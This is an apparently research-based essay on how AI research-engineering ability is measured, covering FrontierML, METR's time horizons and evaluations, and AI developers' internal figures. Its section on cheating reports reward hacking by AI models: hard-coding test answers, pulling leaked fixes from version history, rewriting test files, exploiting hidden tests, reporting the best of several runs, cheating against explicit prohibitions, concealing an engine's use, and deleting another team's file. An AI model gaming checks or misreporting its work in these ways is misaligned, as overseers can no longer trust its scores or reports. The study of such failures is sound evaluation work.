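Unlike the agents in InnovationEval, those in a benchmark from the startup Synthetic Sciences don't know which scores count. According to Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, a news report from November 2026, the company gives each agent an open research problem and 12 hours in a virtual lab with H100 GPUs, scientific papers, datasets and tools for making synthetic data. The agent has to devise its own measures of progress and decide how far to trust them. Synthetic Sciences then scores the finished model or method on a test the agent hasn't seen.

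None of the five models tested reached the high-performance level on any of the 25 challenges. Claude Fable 5.2 did best, with a normalized average of 0.523, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Normalized scores depend on where the benchmark's makers set the bottom and top of the scale, so they are more useful for ranking the models than for judging how close they are to a human researcher.

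Some of the challenges would be hard for anyone. One allows 12 hours to pretrain a language model without backpropagation, the usual way of working out how each weight in a network should change. Researchers have looked for a good replacement for decades.

A low score could mean that the agent had a poor idea, implemented a good one badly or trusted a misleading measure of progress. Synthetic Sciences has released 15 of the challenges with full records of what the agents did, so other researchers can look for the cause. They could, for example, run the hidden test on versions of the method that an agent saved along the way. If the agent's own measure kept rising while the hidden score stayed flat, the agent was probably measuring the wrong thing. If its own measure never rose, the problem was more likely the idea or the code.

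### METR's judgment tasks

In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model METR had previously evaluated had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritize. More practice at passing tests seems unlikely to fix this, because the model never chooses the tests itself. The model also occasionally misread subtle instructions on difficult tasks, which coding practice seems more likely to correct.

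Later evaluations included tests for this kind of weakness. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) used Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, a test of conceptual reasoning. METR (2026) also used the second test for Claude Opus 5.5, and describes it as drawing on a dataset of rated arguments. A program can compare a model's answers with the ratings, so one kind of judgment can be checked automatically. But a model trained to match the ratings would also learn the raters' mistakes, which is one way its judgment might stop improving.

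*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents METR's evidence on public models. Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), describes two of the judgment tasks. In one, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. In the other, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's own researchers scored the designs.

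Designing an evaluation is a good test of research judgment because the designer has to pick something worth measuring and foresee how a model might get a high score without having the skill in question. METR's staff, who design evaluations for a living, rated AI-designed ones and found none useful. On METR's rating scale, however, the ratings rose from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. This bar must therefore be lower than the standard for an evaluation that METR would want to use.

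The change in verbal grades supports Anthropic's claim that hard-to-check skills are improving. It doesn't show whether they are improving as fast as coding, because two verbal grades don't give a rate to compare with the growth of the time horizon, which the same report found was still exponential. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. If judgment is improving more slowly than coding, it may be some time before anyone can measure the difference.

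The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has argued that agents do best on software tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* looked for measurable properties of METR's ordinary tasks that might explain where agents do unusually well, and found little or no support for the hypotheses it tested. Its author attributes this mostly to the limits of the data and the method, so the result is only weak evidence against Greenblatt's view.

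The analysis also cites METR's speculation about why agents do so well on MirrorCode, the test in which they rebuild whole programs. The tasks have precise, checkable specifications, and AI companies may already train on similar ones. If agents need a precise specification to work from, open-ended problems will stay difficult, but if practice matters more, developers could make progress by finding affordable ways to train on them.

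### Ideas, execution and judgment

Several of the failures on these tests came after the model had a good idea, so poor results are weaker evidence that models lack ideas than people often assume.

| Test | What went wrong | Kind of failure |
|---|---|---|
| InnovationEval, method unknown | GPT-5.6 Sol adapted earlier methods for a small gain | Ideas |
| InnovationEval, paper supplied | Fable 5 fell short of the published result | Mainly execution |
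| InnovationEval, method probably known | Fable 5.1 abandoned SDPO after several bad results | Execution, then judgment |
| METR's open-ended research task | Mythos 5 focused on the wrong measures and information | Judgment |
| METR's evaluation design | No design was useful to METR | Ideas or judgment |
| Anthropic's next-step test | Models seldom improved on a researcher's strong decisions | Judgment |
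| FrontierML | No model reached the high level on any challenge | Unclear without the agents' records |

The table shouldn't list the repeated training runs as a failure of judgment, because the models correctly predicted how the reruns would affect their scores. Better judgment wouldn't have helped unless the models also reported their results honestly.

Fable 5.1's failure shows how problems of execution and judgment can combine. Its first attempts at SDPO didn't work, possibly because of a bug or a bad setting. The method had worked for the people who published it, so the agent should have looked for the fault. The agent in the Kirgis experiment made a similar mistake when it dropped promising ideas after testing them on small or artificial datasets. A failed test in ordinary programming usually means that the code is wrong, but when an experiment fails, the researcher has to work out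 whether the problem is the idea, the code or the experiment.

Coding RL seems most likely to help with execution, and better execution would prevent some bad judgments, since an agent whose code works gets fewer misleading results. METR's experience with newer models suggests that better execution isn't enough. METR (2026) found Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, mainly because it did so well in a restricted version of a public contest to train a small language model quickly. METR still thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development, though with some uncertainty.

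Researchers could test whether coding RL improves judgment without using 3,000 GPU-hours per attempt. Anthropic's next-step test requires only one short answer at each decision, and anyone could build a similar test from FrontierML's published records. A researcher could stop each record just before an important choice, ask a model what to do next, and have experts compare its answers before and after coding RL. The test should include moments when the agent was right to continue as well as moments when it went wrong. Otherwise a model could score well by always recommending a change of plan.

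## Cheating on scored tasks

Coding RL rewards any code that passes the tests, even if the code doesn't do what the developer wants. A model trained this way might learn to satisfy the grader instead of doing the task, and might then do the same in ML engineering. Its ML scores could rise without any improvement in its engineering, or fall if an evaluator catches the cheating and counts it as failure.

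### A hard-coded answer and a lucky run

A simple form of reward hacking in programming is to special-case the tests. Suppose a model has to write a function that recognizes prime numbers, and it has access to the tests, which use 7, 10 and 13. A function that returns "yes" for 7 and 13 and "no" for everything else passes all three tests but returns the wrong answer for 11.

Hidden tests prevent this but leave other ways to cheat. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) explains that builders of software-repair tasks usually copy a project's whole repository and reset it to an earlier point, so an agent may recover the real fix from what is left behind. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports agents doing this in both training and testing. On one SWE-bench task, a model looked up the fix in the project's version history and used it to change the faulty function. If RL rewards a model for finding leaked fixes and the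 benchmark has the same leaks, the model's score can rise even though it is no better at repair.

ML engineering offers a way to cheat that needs no leak. An engineer trains the same model ten times, changing only the random starting point, and reports the best score as the method's result. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the expected best of n runs is

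E(best of n) = μ + cₙσ

where cₙ depends only on the number of runs. The table uses a method with a mean accuracy of 80% and a standard deviation of half a point.

| Runs | cₙ | Expected best score | Chance of beating one run of an equally good method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 50% |
| 2 | 0.56 | 80.3% | 67% |
| 5 | 1.16 | 80.6% | 83% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 80.8% | 91% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 81.3% | 99% |

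The last column doesn't depend on scores being normally distributed. With ten runs of one method and one run of an equally good rival, each of the 11 runs is equally likely to come first, so the rival wins one time in 11. Reporting the average of the ten runs would keep the expected score at 80.0% and reduce the random error from 0.5 to 0.16 points.

Whether picking the best of several runs is cheating depends on what the engineer claims. In a Kaggle contest the aim is a good set of predictions, so it is normal to train ten models and submit the one that does best on separate validation data. It is misleading to present the best run as evidence that a method is better, as the agents in InnovationEval did.

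### Training on tasks with loopholes

The most direct evidence on whether cheating carries over comes from experiments that reward it. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b on coding tasks with exploitable graders. They then tested it on programming problems whose tests contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The model's cheating rate on contest-style problems rose from 3% to 38%.

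The cheating rate rose only slightly on similarly altered software-repair tasks and on short writing tasks with a flawed scoring rule, such as a thank-you note graded by how often it uses phrases like "grateful". Khursheed and colleagues also trained models that had first learned written rules, including never to game an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on the coding tasks but cheated less than gpt-oss-20b on the writing tasks. In this experiment, cheating spread much more to similar coding tasks than to other work.

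In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task where they could measure cheating exactly. The model has to combine a few given numbers to reach a target. For example, with 2, 3 and 5 and a target of 25, it could submit (2 + 3) × 5. But the model can also edit the file that states the problem and the file that tests the answer. It could change the target to 10 and submit 2 + 3 + 5, or rewrite the test so that every answer passes. The training reward depends only on the test, but the researchers check the arithmetic separately.

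Only two of eight models learned to cheat from RL alone. The other six got better at the arithmetic, even though the loophole was available throughout. Khalifa and colleagues then fine-tuned the resistant models on 15,599 solutions by a stronger model, o4-mini, before applying the same RL. About 1.2% of those solutions, fewer than 200, contained cheating. This was enough to make one 7-billion-parameter model cheat in 96% of its final attempts. When the researchers removed the cheating examples and repeated the training, the model's cheating rate stayed near zero.

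The cheating also carried over to HumanEval, a test of writing short functions. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated rose from 4% to 41% for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a coding-specialized model. Fine-tuning caused some of that rise, but the share for Qwen3-8B rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after RL. Models that had learned to rewrite tests copied the expected answers into their functions on HumanEval, which suggests that they had learned a general tendency to cheat and not just one method. These rates are approximate because a language model labeled the solutions, and its agreement with human labels was moderate to substantial.

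Khalifa and colleagues leave open whether the habit spreads beyond code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding and looked for wider effects. The fine-tuned model scored 0% on the main measure of misaligned behavior, the same as a model trained without the cheating, but showed some narrower kinds of bad behavior.

Cheating can also spread between tasks without any training. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Among agents that had earlier seen a teammate's cheat accepted, 70% cheated on a new problem, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record. Researchers measuring the effect of coding RL should therefore start each test with an empty record, because one agent's cheat could otherwise affect the scores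 of several others.

None of these experiments tested ML engineering. An experiment could do so by giving an agent a modeling task, leaving the test labels in a folder the agent has been told not to open, and comparing how often it opens the folder before and after coding RL. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) uses this general approach for command-line tasks, planting loopholes so that a program can detect when an agent exploits them.

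Such a test needs a loophole because a high score on a task without one doesn't show what the model has learned to aim for. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it works out what its grader rewards and acts accordingly. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) points out that reward-seeking looks identical to doing the task whenever the grader rewards the intended behavior. Apollo therefore fine-tunes a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards, then checks whether its behavior follows.

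### How often released models cheat

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published cheating rates for 20 models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Each rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs and its Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, puts Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at the high end of the range, with rates of 50.9% and 62.8%.

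The seven lowest rates all belong to models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies work hard on coding agents, so training a model heavily on code evidently doesn't have to make it cheat often. But the comparison can't isolate the effect of coding RL, and small differences in the ranking mean little. Claude Opus 5.5's rate of 4.1%, for example, has an interval from 1.2% to 7.8%.

It would be wrong to subtract these rates from a model's ML scores, because Gray Swan's definition covers crossing boundaries and reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, as well as tampering with a scorer. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using. This is a serious failure, but it wouldn't inflate a medal rate on MLE-bench. Gray Swan pays for its public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

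Cheating rates depend on the task as well as the model. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step. According to the abstract, some models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more often on harder versions. If that pattern held for ML engineering, a low cheating rate on ordinary coding tasks would be a poor predictor of behavior on a difficult research problem. Harder tasks don't always lead to more cheating. One of the models in Khalifa and colleagues' study cheated in 38% of the solutions that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, but in 14% of those on a harder set of LeetCode problems.

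### One model, three time horizons

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the best example of how cheating can spoil a measurement. METR (2026) detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same kind of harness. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained exploits that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

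METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon under three rules for handling these attempts:

| Treatment of detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None reported |

The estimates differ by a factor of at least 24, although they come from the same runs. Discarding the cheating left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most at this level, so the interval in the middle row is very wide. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Based on OpenAI's other benchmark scores and the long-term trend, it thinks the model's software and research abilities were not far beyond those of the best existing models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers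 couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours would put the model about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos.

Whether cheating counts as success also changes how fast models seem to improve. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the earlier GPT-5.4 had a time horizon of 5.7 hours under the standard rule and 13 hours with its exploits counted. The horizon therefore doubled from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.6 Sol under the standard rule, but grew at least twentyfold with exploits counted. These results don't show how much cheating affected the ML tasks.

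### Rescoring the runs

An evaluator has to find the cheating before applying any of these rules. METR runs a model six times on each task, or about 1,000 runs in all. It uses language models and keyword searches to flag suspicious runs, and staff flag others by hand. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide how to score them.

Automatic detection works fairly well when the cheating is blatant. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three methods on programming problems: extra hidden tests, a check for edited test files, and a language model that judged the solution. The language model was very effective in clear cases, and the extra tests added little. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports a manual check of 400 submissions that its criterion had labeled as cheating, which confirmed all 400.

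That check doesn't measure the cheating that the criterion missed. AISI, the UK government's AI security institute, treats its detected rates as lower bounds for this reason. The US standards agency NIST had people confirm each case of successful cheating it reports, but warns that its review tool may have missed others. A missed cheat normally stays in the data as a success. If a model cheats successfully in 20% of attempts and the evaluator catches 90% of those, the remaining cheats add two percentage points to its score.

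The rule greatly affects how much transfer an evaluator measures. Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of ML tasks and never cheats. After coding RL, it could solve 50% honestly, but it cheats successfully in 20% of attempts. The true gain in ability is 10 percentage points. The table shows the gain an evaluator would measure, assuming perfect detection of cheating.

| | Cheats count as failure | Cheats discarded | Cheats count as success |
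|---|---|---|---|
| The model cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve | 0 points | 10 points | 20 points |
| The model cheats only on tasks it couldn't solve | 10 points | 22.5 points | 30 points |

In the first row, the model cheats on some tasks it could have solved honestly. It solves 40% of the tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails 40%. Discarding the cheats leaves 40 successes in every 80 attempts, which is the correct 50%. In the second row, it solves 50% honestly, cheats on 20% and fails 30%. Discarding the cheats removes only tasks it would have failed, so the score rises to 62.5%.

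The evidence on when models cheat supports using the second row as a rough guide. GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating left no usable data for several long tasks, and Khalifa and colleagues saw o4-mini cheat when it couldn't find a correct solution. METR's standard rule is therefore a sensible default, though it will understate ability if a model also cheats on tasks it could have solved. Publishing the score under all three rules shows readers how much the choice of rule changes it.

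### Cheating or unclear instructions?

Some apparent cheating may come from a reasonable reading of a badly written task. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) repeated an experiment in which OpenAI's Astra model plays chess against a strong program. The instructions describe the game as an evaluation of the model's own ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 attempts, winning 19 and drawing one. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could take "your ability" to include them. When Hoang added a definition limiting the phrase to the model's own knowledge and reasoning, Astra used the engine in none of five attempts.

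This small clarification made a large difference, although the result concerns only one task. METR also thinks that the wording of its tasks and the harness instructions can affect how often models cheat. The same doubt applies to some of the training evidence. In the tasks that Khursheed and colleagues used, a test contradicts the written instructions, and a programmer might reasonably assume that the instructions are out of date and follow the test.

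Better task design can prevent much of the cheating without changing the model. In Thaman's benchmark, simple changes to the environment reduced the cheating rate by 5.7 percentage points, or 88%, from about 6.5% to about 0.8%. The models did just as well on the tasks afterward. Thaman also found that in 72% of cheating episodes, the model gave an explicit rationale, often presenting the shortcut as a legitimate solution.

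Ambiguity can't explain every case, however. *When agents prefer hacking to failure* describes an experiment with four leading models on a sorting task. When the task was impossible, the agents often cheated even if the instructions explicitly prohibited it, and they often acknowledged they were being dishonest. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) also reports that agents sometimes break such instructions while referring to them in their reasoning. Astra wasn't wholly innocent in the chess games either, since it never disclosed the engine in its final answers.

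For measurement, the model's reasons matter less than what the score is supposed to measure. Astra lost all five games it played without the engine, so its 19 wins were little evidence of its own chess ability, whether or not it had misunderstood the rules. An ML task whose only instruction is to get "the highest accuracy" has the same weakness, because it leaves unclear whether the agent may rerun an unchanged method and keep the best result. The task could instead require the average of a fixed number of runs. It would be better for the evaluator to rerun the submitted method from new random starting points, which would remove the benefit of a lucky run even if the agent ignored the rule.

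## Developers' internal figures and independent measurements

Public benchmarks fix their tasks and grading rules in advance, but researchers inside AI companies give agents whatever work comes up, and someone has to judge afterward whether the agent did it properly. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each published figures on this kind of work. OpenAI's and Google's figures make agents look far weaker than METR's time horizons do. METR also spent eleven weeks at Anthropic examining how much AI was speeding up the company's research, and found a greater acceleration than the company had reported.

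### OpenAI's agents at work

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. More than half of the agents' successes in the previous six months on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours had involved at least one human intervention.

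OpenAI got these figures by having an AI agent classify records of its researchers' work with coding agents. It grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

In November, OpenAI published new estimates that count only successes without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. OpenAI had updated its method for this comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate.

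Success also varied with the type of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded unaided in an estimated 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs for problems and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running a finished model for its users).

OpenAI's researchers evidently find the agents useful. The median researcher's daily use, valued at list prices, rose from a little over $600 in mid-August to $2,400 in October. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day. But switching to more expensive models also raises the dollar figure, and running time doesn't measure the quality of the work.

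The September report has some informal evidence about one research engineering skill, finding faults in research infrastructure. Several teams held office hours for colleagues whose experiments wouldn't run. Attendance fell during 2026, and one team stopped holding the sessions. Posts to a main internal help channel also fell, and OpenAI knows of no other human-run channel where people asked those questions instead.

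In interviews for the November report, researchers still criticized the agents' research judgment and complained about "AI slop". They said that people had come up with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but that OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key pretraining insights for GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Google's and Anthropic's disclosures

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses Google's internal figures from the Gemini 4 Argon model card to estimate how long a task Google's agents can complete 80% of the time. Naam gives the result only as a ratio to another estimate, but the ratio and that estimate together imply a length of about nine minutes.

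Anthropic reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Claude counts as leading a task if it completes most of the task from a broad prompt under human supervision. Anthropic weights tasks by human working time, and Claude provides some of the ratings.

The 26% is a share of all the work, whereas OpenAI's 46% is a success rate on the work that researchers delegated, so the two figures are not directly comparable. If OpenAI's researchers delegated half their work and agents completed 46% of that half, the agents would have done 23% of the total.

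Anthropic has also made a series of statements about a threshold in its safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the company meets the threshold when it observes its models improving, or expects them to improve, twice as fast as they did before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than, for example, faster growth in computing power.

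In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In early November, it warned in its filing for a share sale that it might be about to reach a factor of 2, and in an amended filing on November 10 it said it had. It based this claim on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The announcement is therefore partly a forecast, and is weak evidence of how well current Claude models do research engineering.

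### METR's investigation of Anthropic

By then METR had published its own findings. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how it reached them. From mid-August until late October, METR kept the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR but supplied free tokens for the analysis.

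METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, this score has grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that this lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do.

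METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. More compute would be the most obvious alternative explanation. But METR had no comparison group of researchers working without AI, so the 80% figure is a judgment rather than an experimental result.

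Readers can't check much of that judgment. Anthropic used its right to redact non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the matter.

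METR's other work for Anthropic also involves some cooperation. For its pre-release evaluation of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR approved the final text. These arrangements make METR less independent than an outside auditor with full control over its work, but METR has still publicly disagreed with Anthropic.

*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the August report with the private one that METR read. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the acceleration was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

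The difference between 1.97 and 2 is not statistically meaningful, since the interval around a similar estimate runs from 1.5 to 2.8, but it matters because the company's policy sets a threshold at 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might already have crossed the early warning threshold.

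This was METR's second such criticism. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR also thought the argument did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do all of it.

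### How much faster are the researchers?

If a company's models improve twice as fast, its researchers must be working much more than twice as fast, according to Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the investigation. Better models come from two sources, more training compute and more efficient algorithms. If AI speeds up only the algorithms, they have to make up for the compute, which keeps growing at its old rate. Suppose algorithms used to provide a share s of progress. To double the total, they must improve m times as fast, where

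s × m + (1 − s) = 2, so m = 1 + 1/s

If algorithms provided half of the earlier progress, m is 3, and if they provided two-thirds, it is 2.5. These are the ends of the range that Cotra considers reasonable.

Finding better algorithms also requires compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, research output depends on labor and experiment compute equally:

output = √(labor × experiment compute)

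If compute stays on its old path, tripling output requires nine times as much effective labor. Allowing for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it, Cotra gets a range of about four to nine times. Good ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra's rough final estimate is ten times. Anthropic staff informally estimate that internal models make them about 12 times as productive.

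The close match isn't strong confirmation, because Cotra's result depends heavily on the assumed importance of experiment compute, and the staff figure comes from the kind of self-report that METR had criticized in May.

Kwa, whose views other people at METR dispute, argues that a large rise in code output needn't mean an equal rise in research. If a researcher's non-coding work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can raise code output only up to a limit. A researcher who splits the day evenly between coding and other work, and needs both to finish anything, could at most double their output even if coding took no time. A larger rise suggests that researchers are writing code they would not have bothered with before. One reader, in the discussion of the post, describes a team that now tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as it used to.

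METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which Bravansky and Mahamud tried to measure the speed-up directly. They randomly assigned people to use either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone eight hours of active working time to make the same fine-tuning script run faster. The people with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the others reached in eight, a speed-up of about 1.8 times (8 / 4.4).

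Random assignment and a fixed task remove two problems with the companies' figures. Better researchers can't choose the better model, and nobody can give the new model easier work. But the study used only one task and had no group working without AI, and METR published the result as a note with less review than its full reports.

The 1.8 therefore compares two models and isn't directly comparable with the staff's 12. If Fable 5 made people 12 times as fast as they would be without AI, Opus 4.6 must already have made them nearly seven times as fast (12 / 1.8). That seems high for this task, though the internal models Anthropic staff use may be stronger than Fable 5.

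### METR's time horizons

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that METR's time horizon was doubling every 3.6 months. Newsroom America reports a doubling time of about four months for the earlier plot. The November update added more open-ended tasks and some that METR estimates would take people far longer than any in the original set.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons. In the original analysis, METR treated the time a person needs for each task as exact, although some of these times came from only a few attempts and others were estimates. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) repeated the analysis with this uncertainty included, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

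The horizons moved much more. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or unusually slow, by as much as individual people typically differ, every horizon would be off by a factor of 2.3. Accounting for failed human attempts makes the tasks look longer, which raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to better testers, a bias that could also change the doubling time.

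### Are real tasks 33 times harder?

Naam compared time horizons based on METR's work with time horizons based on AI developers' internal figures. At 80% success, the METR-based horizons are 33 times as long as the internal ones for OpenAI and 41 times as long for Google. Naam concludes that influential forecasts badly overestimate what AI can do at work.

The longer horizons in this comparison are estimates of what METR would find, based on the models' ECI scores. Naam also gives a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best models on September 1, which is 133 times the estimate for OpenAI and 177 times the one for Google. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. The ratio of 33 therefore compares roughly six and a half hours with 12 minutes.

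OpenAI's published success rates allow a rough check. On a doubling scale, the midpoints of the two time bands are 2.8 and 5.7 hours. In October, the log-odds of success were −0.16 at 2.8 hours and −0.62 at 5.7 hours, so they fell by 0.46 when task length doubled. An 80% success rate corresponds to log-odds of 1.39. At the same rate of change, reaching 80% would require halving the 2.8-hour task length (1.39 + 0.16) / 0.46, or about 3.4, times, which gives 16 minutes.

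This is close to 12 minutes, which suggests that Naam's arithmetic is sound, although it extends a line through two points far beyond the data. With 16 minutes, the ratio would be 24.

The same calculation for March shows how much depends on the choice of 80%.

| Horizon implied by OpenAI's figures | March | October | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| At 50% success | 51 minutes | 2 hours 13 minutes | 2.6 times |
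| At 80% success | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times |

A doubling time of 3.6 months would multiply the horizon by 3.8 over these seven months. The horizon of OpenAI's agents grew more slowly than that at both levels. At the 50% level it doubled about every five months, which is fairly close, but at the 80% level it hardly grew. Naam's finding that OpenAI's horizon grew much more slowly than the forecasts is about the 80% level, so this rough calculation is consistent with it.

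The gap in length is also smaller at a 50% success rate. In METR's early work, 50% horizons were four to six times as long as 80% horizons. If that still holds, six and a half hours at 80% corresponds to 26 to 40 hours at 50%, which is 12 to 18 times OpenAI's figure. More of the real tasks seem to fail for reasons unrelated to their length.

The calculation also helps explain the "research intern" claim. If the line continued to tasks of 24 working hours, or about three days, agents would complete around 17% of them without help. So an agent that can do such tasks under human direction may still fail most of them when working alone.

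### Three objections to the comparison

Naam's addendum takes up three objections, some stronger than others. One is that the ECI may be the wrong basis for estimating horizons, because it is a single score for general ability and models with the same score can differ greatly in how well they handle long tasks. METR has also considered horizons above 16 hours unreliable, which makes the figure of 26.7 hours doubtful. But six and a half hours is within the range METR could measure, and even an error of 2.3 times in Naam's favor would only reduce the ratio from 33 to 14.

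Another objection is that Anthropic may be far ahead, so OpenAI's and Google's figures don't represent the best agents. This could explain much of the ratio of 133, because that ratio uses a horizon for the best models on a given date, which may be another company's. It explains little of the ratio of 33, because Naam calculated that one for matching models. Anthropic hasn't published figures detailed enough to repeat the comparison with Claude.

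The objection about impossible tasks is the best of the three. A researcher may ask an agent to fix a bug that doesn't exist or use data it has no permission to read. METR normally removes broken tasks from its suite, but the tasks researchers delegate in their daily work aren't filtered this way. If a fifth of delegated tasks of every length were impossible, even a perfect agent would succeed only 80% of the time.

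Excluding impossible tasks could change OpenAI's October figures substantially. If a fifth of the tasks were impossible, agents would have completed 57.5% of the possible two-to-four-hour tasks and about 44% of the longer ones. The 80% horizon on possible tasks would be 44 minutes instead of 16, and the ratio would fall from 24 to nine. The figure of a fifth is an assumption, which OpenAI could test by having people attempt a random sample of the tasks that agents failed.

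### Other causes of the gaps

The figures also count different things.

| Figure | Who chooses the tasks | What counts as success | Who or what judges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 46% | Researchers, as they work | Finishing without human help | An automatic classifier |
| Anthropic's 26% | Covers all research and development | Claude does most of the task | Partly Claude |
| METR's time horizon | METR | Meeting the task's standard without cheating | Mostly programs |
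| METR's 1.9 | Benchmark makers | A higher combined score | The benchmarks' graders |
| METR's 1.8 | METR | A faster training script | A timer |

Task selection can raise or lower measured performance. Naam points out that benchmarks a program can grade tend to contain clear-cut tasks and leave out messier work. This lengthens METR's time horizons. OpenAI's researchers give agents messy work, but they can also withhold tasks they expect an agent to get wrong. OpenAI found that high-level planning made up a minimal share of the agents' output in 2026, so its success rates barely reflect this hard part of research.

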